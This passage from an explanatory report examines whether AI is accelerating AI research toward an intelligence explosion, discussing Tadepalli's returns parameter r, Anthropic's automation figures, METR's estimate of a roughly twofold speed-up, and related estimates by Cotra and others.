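Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, since the figure depends on the chosen ranges and on old, patchy data. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the draws. In this model, how quickly AI becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do is a more informative sign of an explosion than the new capabilities people usually watch for.

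That is also the number researchers know least about. Tadepalli's central figure combines four estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten. The one that best matches the definition uses the falling price of answering graduate-level science questions at a fixed level of accuracy, and on its own would give efficiency returns of about 1.4. Gundlach's estimate of the gains that don't depend on scale would give about 0.1.

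The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which may make an explosion look easier than it is. It also treats an AI system that chooses research directions better than any person as merely a more efficient worker on that task. If such judgment could replace thousands of ordinary experiments, the model would understate the chance of an explosion. The model also never reaches full automation, so it is little help in predicting what would happen if AI could do every task.

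### How much of the research AI already does

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80 percent of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. AI completed 1 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic divided this work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI had automated it.

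In a 2026 study of programming in general, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. People still have to decide what to build, review and test the extra code, and fix what breaks.

Neither figure measures r, which compares growth in software quality with growth in research effort. Anthropic's 26 percent measures who does the work. A company could automate a quarter of its research and progress no faster if the remaining three-quarters limited its pace. It could also speed up greatly while r was below 1, because a one-off productivity gain does not show what happens as problems get harder.

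Anthropic's figure is more relevant to Tadepalli's capability condition. The share of work left to people fell from 99 to 74 percent in five months, and at that pace it would halve in a year. Tadepalli's central figures imply that software and compute together would cut it by about 92 percent a year. The comparison is rough, because METR measures which tasks a model can complete half the time, while Anthropic measures how much work its staff actually hand over. But the difference suggests that success on test tasks leads to automated research more slowly than Tadepalli assumes.

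The 180 and 30 percent figures are even further from measuring r, because most of the programmers were not trying to improve AI and a new release may be no better than the old one. The figures do illustrate the problem of stubborn tasks, since speeding up one stage of the work by a factor of 2.8 raised the output of the whole process by a factor of only 1.3.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most tests of AI research cover programming and neglect the choice of research ideas. They recommend that companies also track how many people they employ, how they divide their compute and how their researchers spend their time. To estimate r, economists would need to know how much companies spend on people, on experiments and on running AI researchers.

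Even controlled trials of AI tools have become difficult. METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer tools speed them up, but the trial can no longer show by how much. Some programmers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they did not want to do that work without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took.

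### The change of pace at Anthropic

The closest thing to a direct measurement of AI's effect on AI progress appeared in November 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main estimate at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. But other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies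 lowers the estimate to 1.4.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

A doubled pace does not establish that r is above 1. Anthropic kept adding people and chips throughout the period, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's growth in compute spending at fourfold a year. METR found that compute did not cause the acceleration, but compute could still be responsible for much of the underlying progress. A software-driven explosion would have to keep accelerating without these added resources.

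Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates from the doubled pace of progress how much AI must be helping. Capability depends on compute and algorithms, so if algorithms alone cause the acceleration, they must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms come from researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. Because faster work uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra suggests that researchers are now working about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

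Cotra finds this alarming because the next models should speed researchers up even more. A simple extrapolation of compounding gains would bring superintelligence within a year. But the frictions are also strong, since researchers who work ten times as fast have only doubled the pace of progress. Cotra also argues that AI's help must keep growing just to maintain the new pace, because each further improvement takes more work than the last. This rising difficulty is the complexity brake, and r is meant to capture whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty does.

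How much progress speeds up when researchers work faster is disputed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one the company had observed, or about 40 times. The post's own estimate is that five times would be enough, if researchers really do everything five times as fast. Someone who produces four times as much code is not necessarily doing everything four times as fast.

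Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, the point where AI can keep accelerating progress without any growth in human labour or compute. They conclude that newer systems are probably approaching it. METR's later findings mostly agree with theirs. According to Globaia, METR found that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

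Anthropic's safety policy sets a lower threshold, which Cotra thinks the company has already crossed. It requires only that AI has doubled the pace of progress, compared with the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. A company could meet that condition and then stay at the doubled pace for years. However, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.
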